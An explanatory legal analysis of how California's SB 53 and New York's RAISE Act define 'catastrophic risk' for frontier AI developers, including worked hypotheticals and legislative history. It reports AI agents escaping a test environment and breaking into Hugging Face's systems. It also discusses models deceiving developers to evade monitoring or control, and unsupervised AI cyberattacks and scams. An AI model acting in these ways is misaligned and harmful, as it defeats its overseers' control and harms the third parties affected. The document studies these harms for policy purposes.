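# Catastrophic-risk definitions in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and the societal harms they leave out

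## What the two laws require of AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are state laws governing the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Both require those companies to assess "catastrophic risk", publish how they manage it, and report certain incidents to the state. In short, the term covers only single incidents of listed kinds that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It excludes discrimination, psychological harm to users, manipulation and other widespread harms, and lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about whether a law of this type should cover them.

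California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, as the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows, and has applied since January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of its text now deliberately matches California's word for word. In the Governor of New York's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul presented the two laws as a "unified benchmark" in the absence of federal rules.

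### Who must comply

Whether the laws cover a developer depends first on the model it trains. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or begins to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic are the usual examples. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models above the computing threshold, though that estimate is now more than a year old.

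The two laws mostly do not cover organisations that only use AI. A landlord who screens tenants with someone else's model is a deployer, and buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself make a business a developer, as the National Law Review explained in a November 2026 guide to the New York law. It is less clear whether a business that substantially retrains a model becomes a developer. New York also limits its act to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at accredited New York universities. California's statute has neither provision.

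### The duties

The heaviest obligation, which applies only to large frontier developers, is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document setting out how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The enacted California text, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover. These include the capability thresholds at which the developer would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it applies once a model reaches them, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model), and its handling of risks from models it uses only in-house. The developer must review the framework every year. It may change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason.

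The two states' framework requirements are nearly identical, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Whether a regulator could act on that difference is untested.

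Second, a frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the report on tests and results that developers already tend to publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains these items.

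Large frontier developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, whether or not those models are later released. In both states, the summaries are due every three months by default. In California, the developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the state has to agree to it.

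Frontier developers of every size must also report critical safety incidents. The statutes recognise four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

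Members of the public can file reports too. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers among the employees responsible for these risks, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent.

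Under both laws, the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalise it for failing to do what it said it would do. Neither statute sets a level of danger above which a model is too risky to release, and neither lets an official stop a release because the model is unsafe. New York comes closest to a prohibition by barring a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the programme's costs. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so this is a registration requirement that doesn't depend on whether the model is safe.

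*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose principles informed SB 53, summed up this approach as "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that legislators risk entrenching bad policy if they make rules too early and leaving the public exposed if they make them too late. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design and disclose the risk management, and public bodies check their claims. Awkwardly, this means that a company that promises more in its framework has more commitments it could breach.

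### How much depends on "catastrophic risk"

The term "catastrophic risk" appears in almost all of these duties. The framework is defined as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk. The thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluations, added summaries in the transparency report, filings on internal use and ban on misleading statements about a model's dangers all concern it too. California's whistleblower protections cover disclosures about dangers "resulting from a catastrophic risk" and about breaches of the act. SB 53 also preempts, or overrides, recent city and county measures only where they concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

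The main duty that does not depend on catastrophic risk is the basic transparency report, which a developer must publish however harmless the model. If a company generally forbids customers to use its model for tenant screening, it must list that restriction, but it does not have to test whether the model treats applicants of different races differently, or disclose the results if it has. Two of the four kinds of reportable incident are also partly independent of catastrophic risk, since a single injury is enough when a developer loses control of a model or an intruder gains access to its weights.

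The definition of catastrophic risk determines what developers must look for, but people attribute a much wider range of harms to AI. These harms fall roughly into three kinds, and the statutes name only one.

Catastrophic harm is sudden and very large. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) gives the standard examples: an AI-made bioweapon and an attack that brings down the power grid.

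Interaction harm arises from a person's exchanges with an AI system. For example, a user can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or a chatbot can encourage a teenager to hurt himself. California aimed at harms like these in SB 1119, a 2026 law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

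Societal harm affects groups or institutions and builds up over many uses, even if no single use looks alarming. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that AI can worsen discrimination and spread disinformation, and points to its use in tenant screening, hiring, lending and insurance claims.

Interaction harms and societal harms can overlap. A chatbot that flatters one user into a bad decision causes an interaction harm, and the same behavior across a hundred million users could plausibly cause a societal one. A developer can fully meet its risk-assessment duties under both statutes without examining either kind of harm. Both laws state that their duties add to, rather than replace, existing legal obligations.

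### Deadlines, penalties and enforcers

The two laws differ more in their machinery than in their substance.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious physical injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same |
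| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years; $1,000 a day for failing to file |

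The civil-penalty clauses in both statutes apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish the basic transparency report, report incidents promptly and make honest statements about catastrophic risk, but it faces no penalty under those clauses if it fails to do so. The penalties for large developers are modest. A $1 million penalty would be about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

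### Where things stand in December 2026

New York opened its registration portal for large frontier developers on 10 November, and they must register by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will run the scheme. Its first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, whom Hochul made deputy director for the RAISE Act in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks and will evaluate advanced systems independently, The Paypers reported in November; it has $55 million in donations and capital. If DIGIT uses the centre well, New York will have some capacity to check developers' claims, which the act itself does not guarantee.

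New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, enforces the RAISE Act in court. On 17 November she announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to lead this work. The unit's other responsibilities include the state's rules on chatbots and data security, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), so one team will deal with both catastrophic risk and some interaction harms. The unit was still recruiting lawyers in late November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

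California's SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but no suit for a civil penalty under it appears to have become public. The law's most prominent test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack.

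Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell how many of either the state has received. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries of incidents. States can also act under other laws. According to Legal 500, attorneys general acting over AI harms, including intrusions by AI agents, have generally relied on consumer protection law.

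The hack changed the politics. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI itself wanted SB 53 amended to make developers monitor models for such conduct during training and testing. On 9 September Newsom signed two bills setting up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Nine days later he ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, ways to verify companies' frameworks independently and to make a range of loss-of-control incidents reportable. On 18 November his office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Mandatory standards would be a substantial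 change, because developers write their own under SB 53.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it does not require the same review for the definition of "catastrophic risk".

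## How the definition of catastrophic risk works

California and New York define catastrophic risk in one long sentence, to which they add three exclusions and a rule about share prices. The sentence is the same in both states apart from numbering and the way figures are written, as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act show. It contains six conditions:

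- the risk is foreseeable and material;
- it comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model;
- that activity would contribute materially to the harm;
- the harm is large enough, which means either more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion;
- the harm arises from a single incident;
- in that incident the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carries out a cyberattack or a listed crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

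A risk almost certainly has to meet all six. The only real doubt is whether the last two apply to deaths and injuries or only to property damage, because the grammar of the sentence is ambiguous.

### A foreseeable and material risk

Because the definition concerns risk, a developer has to look for danger before anything has gone wrong. Neither statute sets a probability for "foreseeable" or "material". One company might treat a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an engineered epidemic as material because so many people would die, while another might dismiss it as remote. The developer initially decides which risks qualify, since it writes the thresholds in its frontier AI framework.

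The four activities cover a model's whole life, so a model that nobody outside the company has used can still pose a catastrophic risk. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Even before deployment, thieves might copy the model's stored weights and use them to plan an attack, or the model might escape during an internal test.

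SB 53's whistleblower chapter repeats the definition but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model of any size. The law can therefore protect an employee who handles safety risks at a frontier developer when they report a catastrophic danger from a smaller model, even though the developer doesn't have to assess that model in its framework.

Material contribution is a looser test than being the main cause. If a terrorist has the money, laboratory and intent for an attack, and a model solves the one step he could not, the developer's release of that model may well have contributed materially to the attack. Neither state defines how much help is enough. New York's act allows a large frontier developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. California's has no matching clause, but it doesn't seem to prevent the same argument.

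### More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion

The count of people combines deaths and serious injuries and must exceed 50, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. An earlier version of SB 53 set the figure at more than 100 deaths, according to a 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The human and financial thresholds are separate, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither.

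Neither statute defines "serious injury", though the statutes use narrower phrases elsewhere. The 24-hour reporting deadline depends on a risk of death or "serious physical injury", and two kinds of critical safety incident depend on death or "bodily injury". Since lawmakers left out "physical" here, a lawyer could reasonably argue that severe psychiatric injury counts. For example, a mass poisoning that left 60 people with lasting trauma might qualify even if their bodies recovered. Most psychological harm from chatbots would still fall outside the definition, because it would also have to meet the conditions on incident and conduct.

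Property can be tangible or intangible, so it includes software, data and money in a bank account as well as buildings. In its September 2025 analysis of the final bill, the same Assembly committee paraphrased the test as damage to "rights in money or property". The statutes give no method for valuing property, which could matter a great deal. A database worth $500 million to a company's business might cost only $5 million to rebuild. Lost income is even harder to count as property damage, since a wage that someone hoped to earn is not obviously property that they had.

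Both states' laws expressly exclude a fall in the value of equity from damage to property. If hackers destroy $300 million of a company's records and its market value drops by $4 billion, only the $300 million counts towards the $1 billion threshold. Without this rule, an attack on almost any very large listed company could pass the threshold because of a one-day fall in its share price. The rule concerns a loss of value, so the theft of the shares themselves would presumably still count.

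### The three kinds of conduct

The weapons part of the definition covers a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, even if a person is in charge throughout. To explain the concern, the Assembly committee said that a search engine can direct someone to material about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can synthesise the material and guide the person through making a new pathogen. This part does not cover help with ordinary explosives or firearms, however many people they kill.

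*Unsupervised attacks and crimes.* The model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct must be either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Theft includes theft by false pretense, roughly stealing by deception. The comparison with a human avoids the problem that a court cannot convict software. But crimes such as murder and theft generally depend on what the offender intended, and neither statute specifies how to judge intent for a model.

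The requirement that the model act without meaningful oversight also applies to cyberattacks. If a criminal gang uses a model to write malicious code and directs the attack at each stage, the attack does not fit this part of the definition, even if it does $10 billion of damage. The attack probably does fit if the gang gives the model one instruction and leaves it running for a month. Many cases fall between these two examples, and the only test for them is whether the oversight was "meaningful".

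*Evading control.* The model must evade the control of its frontier developer or its user. This is the broadest of the three in one respect, because the model's conduct need not resemble a crime. If a model running a chemical plant slipped out of its operator's control and caused an explosion that killed 70 people, the conduct would qualify whether or not the deaths amounted to murder. But "evading" suggests more than a simple error. It would be hard to say that a model had evaded anyone's control if it misread a sensor and gave the operator a wrong figure.

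### The exclusions

Some risks fall outside the definition even if they meet the conditions above.

Information that a model outputs does not count towards catastrophic risk if it is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. If a model recites a paragraph from a chemistry textbook, the developer can cite the textbook as that source, but not another company's chatbot. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model gathers fragments from thirty papers, fills in the missing steps and corrects the user's mistakes. Every fragment may be public, but the finished protocol is probably not available anywhere in a similar form. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not apply to what a model does, such as breaking into a network.

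The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, such as a military cyber operation that uses a frontier model. It still covers unlawful federal activity and the activity of state and foreign governments.

Finally, the definition excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This mostly repeats the contribution test. It helps a developer whose model was one component of a larger system that failed for some other reason, but it is not a general defence for models built into other products. An AI agent nearly always combines a model with other software, and the model's developer must still assess the risk if the model's part in the harm is material.

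### Size and conduct must both be present

Under the statutes, a risk is catastrophic only if the harm is large enough and arises from an incident involving weapons assistance, unsupervised crime or evasion of control by the model. Several published summaries get this structure wrong. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the size of the harm and the three kinds of model behavior as four alternatives, any of which would make a risk catastrophic. Jon Iwry's guide for Wharton's Accountable AI Lab does the same.

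If the four elements were alternatives, a model likely to escape a test environment without harming anyone would pose a catastrophic risk. So would a model likely to contribute to a billion-dollar loss by any route, including repeated bad investment advice. Under the actual text, neither would qualify, because the escape does too little harm and giving bad investment advice is not a kind of conduct the definition covers.

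Both summaries also refer to "50 or more people". The statutory figure is *more than* 50, so the smallest qualifying number is 51.

The law firm Goodwin combines the size and conduct requirements correctly, but it introduces the conduct with "includes scenarios such as", wrongly implying that the three kinds are only examples. In its summary of the RAISE Act, another law firm, Wiley, mistakenly limits evasion of control to evasion that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". That phrase comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, where it qualifies a model's deception of its developer. Using it to define catastrophic risk would be circular.

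### Whether deaths must come from a single incident

The definition lists death and injury, then property damage, then the words "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model" doing one of the listed things. It is unclear from the grammar alone whether those words apply to death and injury or only to property damage.

Under what can be called the shared reading, a harm counts only if it occurs in a single incident of a listed kind, whether it is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or the loss of more than $1 billion of property.

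On the property-only reading, the single-incident requirement applies only to property damage. The list of conduct modifies the word "incident", so deaths would not have to involve weapons, unsupervised crime or evasion of control either. Any foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model would contribute to 51 deaths, over any period and by any means, would count as catastrophic. Bad medical advice and conversations that encourage suicide could both qualify.

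California's "last antecedent rule" supports the property-only reading. Under this rule, which Chief Justice Bird set out in *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982), a qualifying phrase normally applies to the words immediately before it and not to earlier ones. In that case, a sheriff's department had moved a deputy to a lower-paid post because of poor performance. The law let officers appeal punitive action, which it defined with a list of measures ending in "transfer for purposes of punishment". The county argued that "for purposes of punishment" applied to the whole list, so that a demotion or pay cut for poor performance carried no right of appeal. The California Supreme Court held that the phrase applied only to "transfer", so the deputy could appeal.

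Punctuation mattered in that case because a comma before a qualifying phrase is evidence that the phrase applies to everything in the list, and there was no such comma. The official copy of SB 53 in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also has no comma between "property" and "arising". The position of the phrase supports the property-only reading too. In a later insurance case, quoted in Lewis Brisbois' *Yahoo, Inc. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA*, the same court observed that the rule works most readily when a modifier immediately follows the last item in a list. SB 53 has only two items, but the modifier immediately follows the second.

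However, *White* also recognised two exceptions, and both favour the shared reading. The first covers a phrase that applies as naturally to the earlier items as to the last. The phrase in the deputy's case did not qualify, because a written reprimand is already a punishment and the extra words would have been redundant. "Arising from a single incident" is not redundant when applied to deaths.

The other exception applies where the sense of the whole act requires a wider reach, and the list of crimes, which includes murder and assault, suggests that it does here. If the list governed only property damage, those two crimes would matter only when they destroyed more than $1 billion of property, which the Legislature is unlikely to have intended. The same problem arises with biological weapons, whose main danger is to people. In SB 53's opening findings, the Legislature gave AI-enabled hacking,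 biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risk, and these correspond closely to the listed conduct.

The legislative history supports the same conclusion. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis listed deaths and property damage in separate bullet points, then stated that "such harm must arise from a single incident". The analysis is good evidence of what members thought they were voting for, though it is not law.

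SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes. California's Attorney General could use this clause to argue for the property-only reading, citing a finding about alerting the public to "serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems and arguing that sixty deaths are serious whether they occur in one incident or several. But the findings describe the act's purposes mainly in terms of catastrophe, so the clause seems more useful for settling close questions, such as whether a series of linked attacks is one incident, than for removing conditions from half of the definition.

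Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* explains that the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous statute against the state, is a rule of criminal law. The penalties in SB 53 are civil, so a developer may not be able to use the rule to counter the clause.

A court might not even accept that the sentence is ambiguous, because under California's approach a meaning that is unreasonable in context does not create an ambiguity. The Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, illustrates this with a rule against smoking in restaurants, which nobody would take to concern people who are on fire. The property-only reading is less absurd, but it would turn a law about sudden disasters into one that covers almost any fatal product defect in a frontier model.

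The shared reading is therefore much stronger. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on it, and a ruling may not come soon, because only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under either law. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, but the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, and mentioned none under SB 53. *White* also does not bind New York's courts, and the RAISE Act has no liberal-construction clause.

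### What counts as one incident

Even on the shared reading, someone has to decide where one incident stops and another begins. Neither statute defines the word.

Insurance law has long dealt with this problem because policies often limit what an insurer pays for each accident. Claims Journal (2010) described a dispute in Georgia over a driver who hit and killed a cyclist and, just over a second later, struck and injured another man. Her policy paid up to $100,000 per accident and did not define "accident". The insurer argued that this was one accident, and the claimants argued that it was two.

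Courts and scholars count accidents in different ways, which Murray sets out in the *Yale Law Journal*. A cause theory counts by what set off the losses, so one driver's lapse is one accident. An effect theory counts the losses themselves, so two injured people are two accidents. Murray criticises the cause theory as inconsistent and proposes testing whether the losses were independent of each other.

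A court wouldn't have to borrow any of this for an AI statute, but it would face the same choice. Suppose one flaw in a model's training leads it to contribute to a thousand separate harms. These might count as one incident under a cause theory, but would count as a thousand under an effect theory. The Attorney General would prefer the cause theory, because the losses could then be added together, and the developer would prefer the effect theory.

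The wording helps somewhat to define a single incident, because the incident must involve the model *doing* one of the listed things. This ties the incident to the model's conduct rather than the developer's decision to release the model, so it is difficult to treat a faulty release and everything that follows as one long incident. A single operation by one model, or by a group of copies working together, fits the wording more naturally, even if it has many victims.

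New York could settle some of this without a court case. DIGIT, the office that will run its scheme, can adopt rules to implement the act, and that power seems to cover defining a single incident. DIGIT could not remove the single-incident condition, because an agency can't rewrite a statute. In California, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make rules only to recognise equivalent federal reporting requirements, so clarification would have to come from the courts or the Legislature.

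### Five invented cases

The cases below apply the conditions to particular events, assuming that a large frontier developer made the model, that the risk was foreseeable and material, and that the model contributed materially to the harm.

| Case | Is the harm large enough? | Is it a single incident? | Is the conduct listed? | Is it a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical weapon seriously injures 51 people | Yes, by one person | Yes | Yes, weapons help | Yes |
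| An autonomous cyberattack destroys $1.3 billion of data | Yes | Yes, if it is one operation | Yes, cyberattack | Yes |
| An autonomous scam takes $4,000 from each of 300,000 people | Yes, $1.2 billion in all | Open to argument | Yes, theft by false pretense | Depends on how a court counts incidents |
| 60 people die by suicide after 60 separate chatbot conversations | Yes | No | Almost certainly not | No, on the shared reading |
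| A hiring tool wrongly rejects 40,000 people, who each lose $50,000 in pay | Doubtful, as lost pay may not be property | Probably not | No | No |

A man with little training asks a model how to make a nerve agent. The model works out how to make it from chemicals he can buy, diagnoses why his first attempt failed, and advises him on dispersal. He releases the agent in a railway station, seriously injuring 51 people but killing no one.

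This is close to the case that lawmakers had in mind. The model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon, there was one release, and the absence of deaths makes no difference. The man directed everything, but the weapons category doesn't require the model to act alone. The developer's best defense would be the exclusion for public information, which is weak here because no textbook diagnosed the failed attempt. If one of the 51 people had only sore eyes and went home after an hour, there would be 50 serious injuries, too few to meet the definition. The event would also fall outside the definition, at any scale, if the man had built an ordinary bomb.

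In the cyberattack scenario, a company gives an AI agent broad internet access and leaves it to work unattended. The agent writes a self-spreading program that gets into the systems of 400 businesses and wipes records worth $1.3 billion.

The data counts as property because the definition includes intangible property. The conduct also qualifies, because it was a cyberattack carried out without human supervision. The 400 victims probably count as a single incident, because one program spread from one source in one operation. Small changes to the facts would matter more than the number of victims. If the $1.3 billion consisted of $700 million in destroyed data and a $600 million fall in share prices, the total would be below the threshold, because lost equity value doesn't count. If human hackers had chosen each target and approved each step, the attack would have been supervised, and it would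 qualify only if the model had also evaded the control of its developer or user.

In a hypothetical scam, an AI agent running without supervision phones people in the cloned voices of their relatives and asks for emergency money. Over three weeks, 300,000 people each send $4,000.

The losses total $1.2 billion. Money is property, and obtaining it by a false story is theft by false pretense, so the scam meets the size and conduct requirements. The grammatical dispute doesn't affect the result, because both readings require property damage to arise from a single incident. Whether the scam meets the definition therefore depends on whether it was one incident or 300,000.

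The Attorney General would argue that one agent carried out one plan, and that a cause theory is the sensible way to count incidents. The Attorney General could add that lawmakers chose to list theft by false pretense. A single victim rarely loses more than $1 billion to deception, so if each victim made a separate incident, those words would have almost no effect. Courts try to avoid readings that leave words without effect, as Bird noted in *White*. The developer would reply that one false instruction to a bank could conceivably cause a loss of that size, and that lawmakers wrote "single" to exclude harms that accumulate victim by victim.

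The Attorney General seems to have the stronger argument if one agent, or a coordinated group of agents, ran the whole campaign. In California, the liberal-construction clause would help that argument. If several thousand unconnected criminals had each used the same model to set up their own scam, the losses would be just as large, but it would be very hard to call the scams a single incident.

**The suicides.** Over a year, 60 people in distress talk to the same chatbot. In each conversation it encourages the person's despair, and all 60 later die by suicide.

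Sixty deaths exceed the threshold, but on the shared reading they come from 60 separate incidents with one death in each. The Attorney General might answer that they form a single incident because one flaw lay behind them all, such as an update that made the chatbot too ready to agree with its users. Even if a court accepted this, the case would still lack the conduct that the definition requires. The chatbot did not help with a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Encouraging someone to take their own life is not on the list of conduct, and it fits poorly under murder or assault, which are. Treating a chatbot that broke its developer's rules on self-harm as having evaded its developer's control would turn nearly every malfunction into an evasion.

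This is the only one of the five cases where the grammatical question could change the answer. On the property-only reading, the deaths would not have to arise from a single incident or from the listed conduct, and the developer would have to assess this risk. The example assumes that the chatbot contributed materially to each death, but that could still be disputed. If it had contributed materially to only 50 of the 60, the total would be one short of the threshold.

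In a hypothetical case, employers across the country screen job applicants with a tool built on a frontier model. Because its scoring is biased, the tool wrongly rejects 40,000 qualified people over 18 months, and each of them loses $50,000 in pay.

The losses come to $2 billion, twice the threshold, but it is doubtful that they count. The applicants never had the jobs, so they lost the chance to earn money, not money they owned. Thousands of decisions by different employers over 18 months are also hard to describe as one incident. These points are at least arguable, and different facts might remove them. For example, one very large employer could reject all 40,000 people in a single night.

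The tool's conduct would not meet the definition even if it had rejected four million people. Unfair rejection does not involve a weapon, a cyberattack or any of the listed crimes, and the tool did not evade anyone's control, because it did the job employers gave it.

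## How the definition was narrowed between 2024 and 2026

Both states' current definition of catastrophic risk comes from SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Over the next eighteen months, lawmakers in the two states rewrote the definition several times. Most changes narrowed it, but a few widened it, including one that halved the number of casualties required. Lawmakers mainly removed harms that build up over many events, as well as cyberattacks in which a person directs the model. They never removed discrimination, manipulation or emotional dependence, because no version had named them.

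| Version | People killed or seriously injured | Financial loss | Must it be one incident? | Conduct covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | No | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes with limited human oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity |
| SB 53 as of 8 July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion in "rights in money or property" | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | Expert-level weapons help; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; extortion, theft and serious or violent felonies with limited human intervention; evading control |
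| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property, ignoring falls in share value | Yes | Expert-level weapons help; cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; evading control |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in "rights in money or property" | No | Creation or use of a weapon of the listed types; crimes with no meaningful human intervention |
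| RAISE Act as amended, 27 March 2026 | More than 50 | As in SB 53 as enacted | Yes | As in SB 53 as enacted |

### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The earlier bill used the term "critical harm" and attached stricter requirements and higher penalties to it. According to the July 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm before releasing it, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The maximum penalty for a first offense was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Since the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, that maximum would have been at least $10 million, ten times California's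 current maximum.

SB 1047 listed three specific kinds of critical harm and added a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. The Attorney General could have used this provision to argue that an unforeseen type of disaster counted. The catch-all probably would not have covered biased hiring, because the harm had to threaten public safety and be about as grave as a mass-casualty attack.

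The July 2025 version of SB 53 had a closed list, without the catch-all. The committee gave no reason for leaving it out. A plausible reason is that a company can't easily set testing thresholds for a harm the law does not describe, but this is an inference.

Newsom's veto message doesn't explain the change either. He objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical evidence about where the technology was heading.

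In the long passage the committee reproduced, Newsom did not call the definition of critical harm too broad. His complaint about critical decisions arguably pointed towards a law on uses such as hiring and lending, where discrimination is a central concern. SB 53 did not take that approach and still selects models by computing power.

### What changed in SB 53 during the summer of 2025

In July the committee said the bill's threshold of more than 100 casualties was high and would capture "only the most dire situations". The amendments printed in the same document lowered it to more than 50. This widened the definition to include, for example, a nerve-agent attack that seriously injured 70 people.

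The committee discussed other amendments at length, including those on audits, company revenue and penalties, but gave no reason for halving the casualty threshold. The closest it came to an explanation was a line introducing "various clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", although this change seems substantive.

The July wording covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The committee's September analysis shows that only "single incident" was left by 5 September. The longer phrase would have settled one of the hardest cases under the enacted law, the automated scam with 300,000 victims, because that is plainly a scheme even if it is not a single incident.

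The deletion also gives developers an argument in court. When legislators strike words from a bill before passing it, judges often infer that the legislators did not want the law to cover what those words described. A developer could argue that the Legislature considered schemes and decided to leave them out. The Attorney General could reply that a coordinated scheme was always one incident and that the deleted words were redundant, but that reply is harder to make than if the words had never been in the bill.

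Even the July wording would not have covered the biased hiring tool or the 60 suicides after separate chatbot conversations. It required the course of conduct to involve a "dangerous capability", and the bill's list of dangerous capabilities did not include unfairly rejecting applicants or encouraging suicide.

The change from "rights in money or property" to "property" probably narrowed the definition slightly. A worker's claim to unpaid wages fits the older phrase better. But the amendments also defined property to include intangible property, which should cover money in a bank, and added "loss of" property, which makes it clearer that theft counts. In September the committee was still using the older phrase to describe the bill, so either its staff had overlooked the change or they thought it made little difference. The exclusion for falls in share value, which legislators added between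 July and September, changed the financial test much more.

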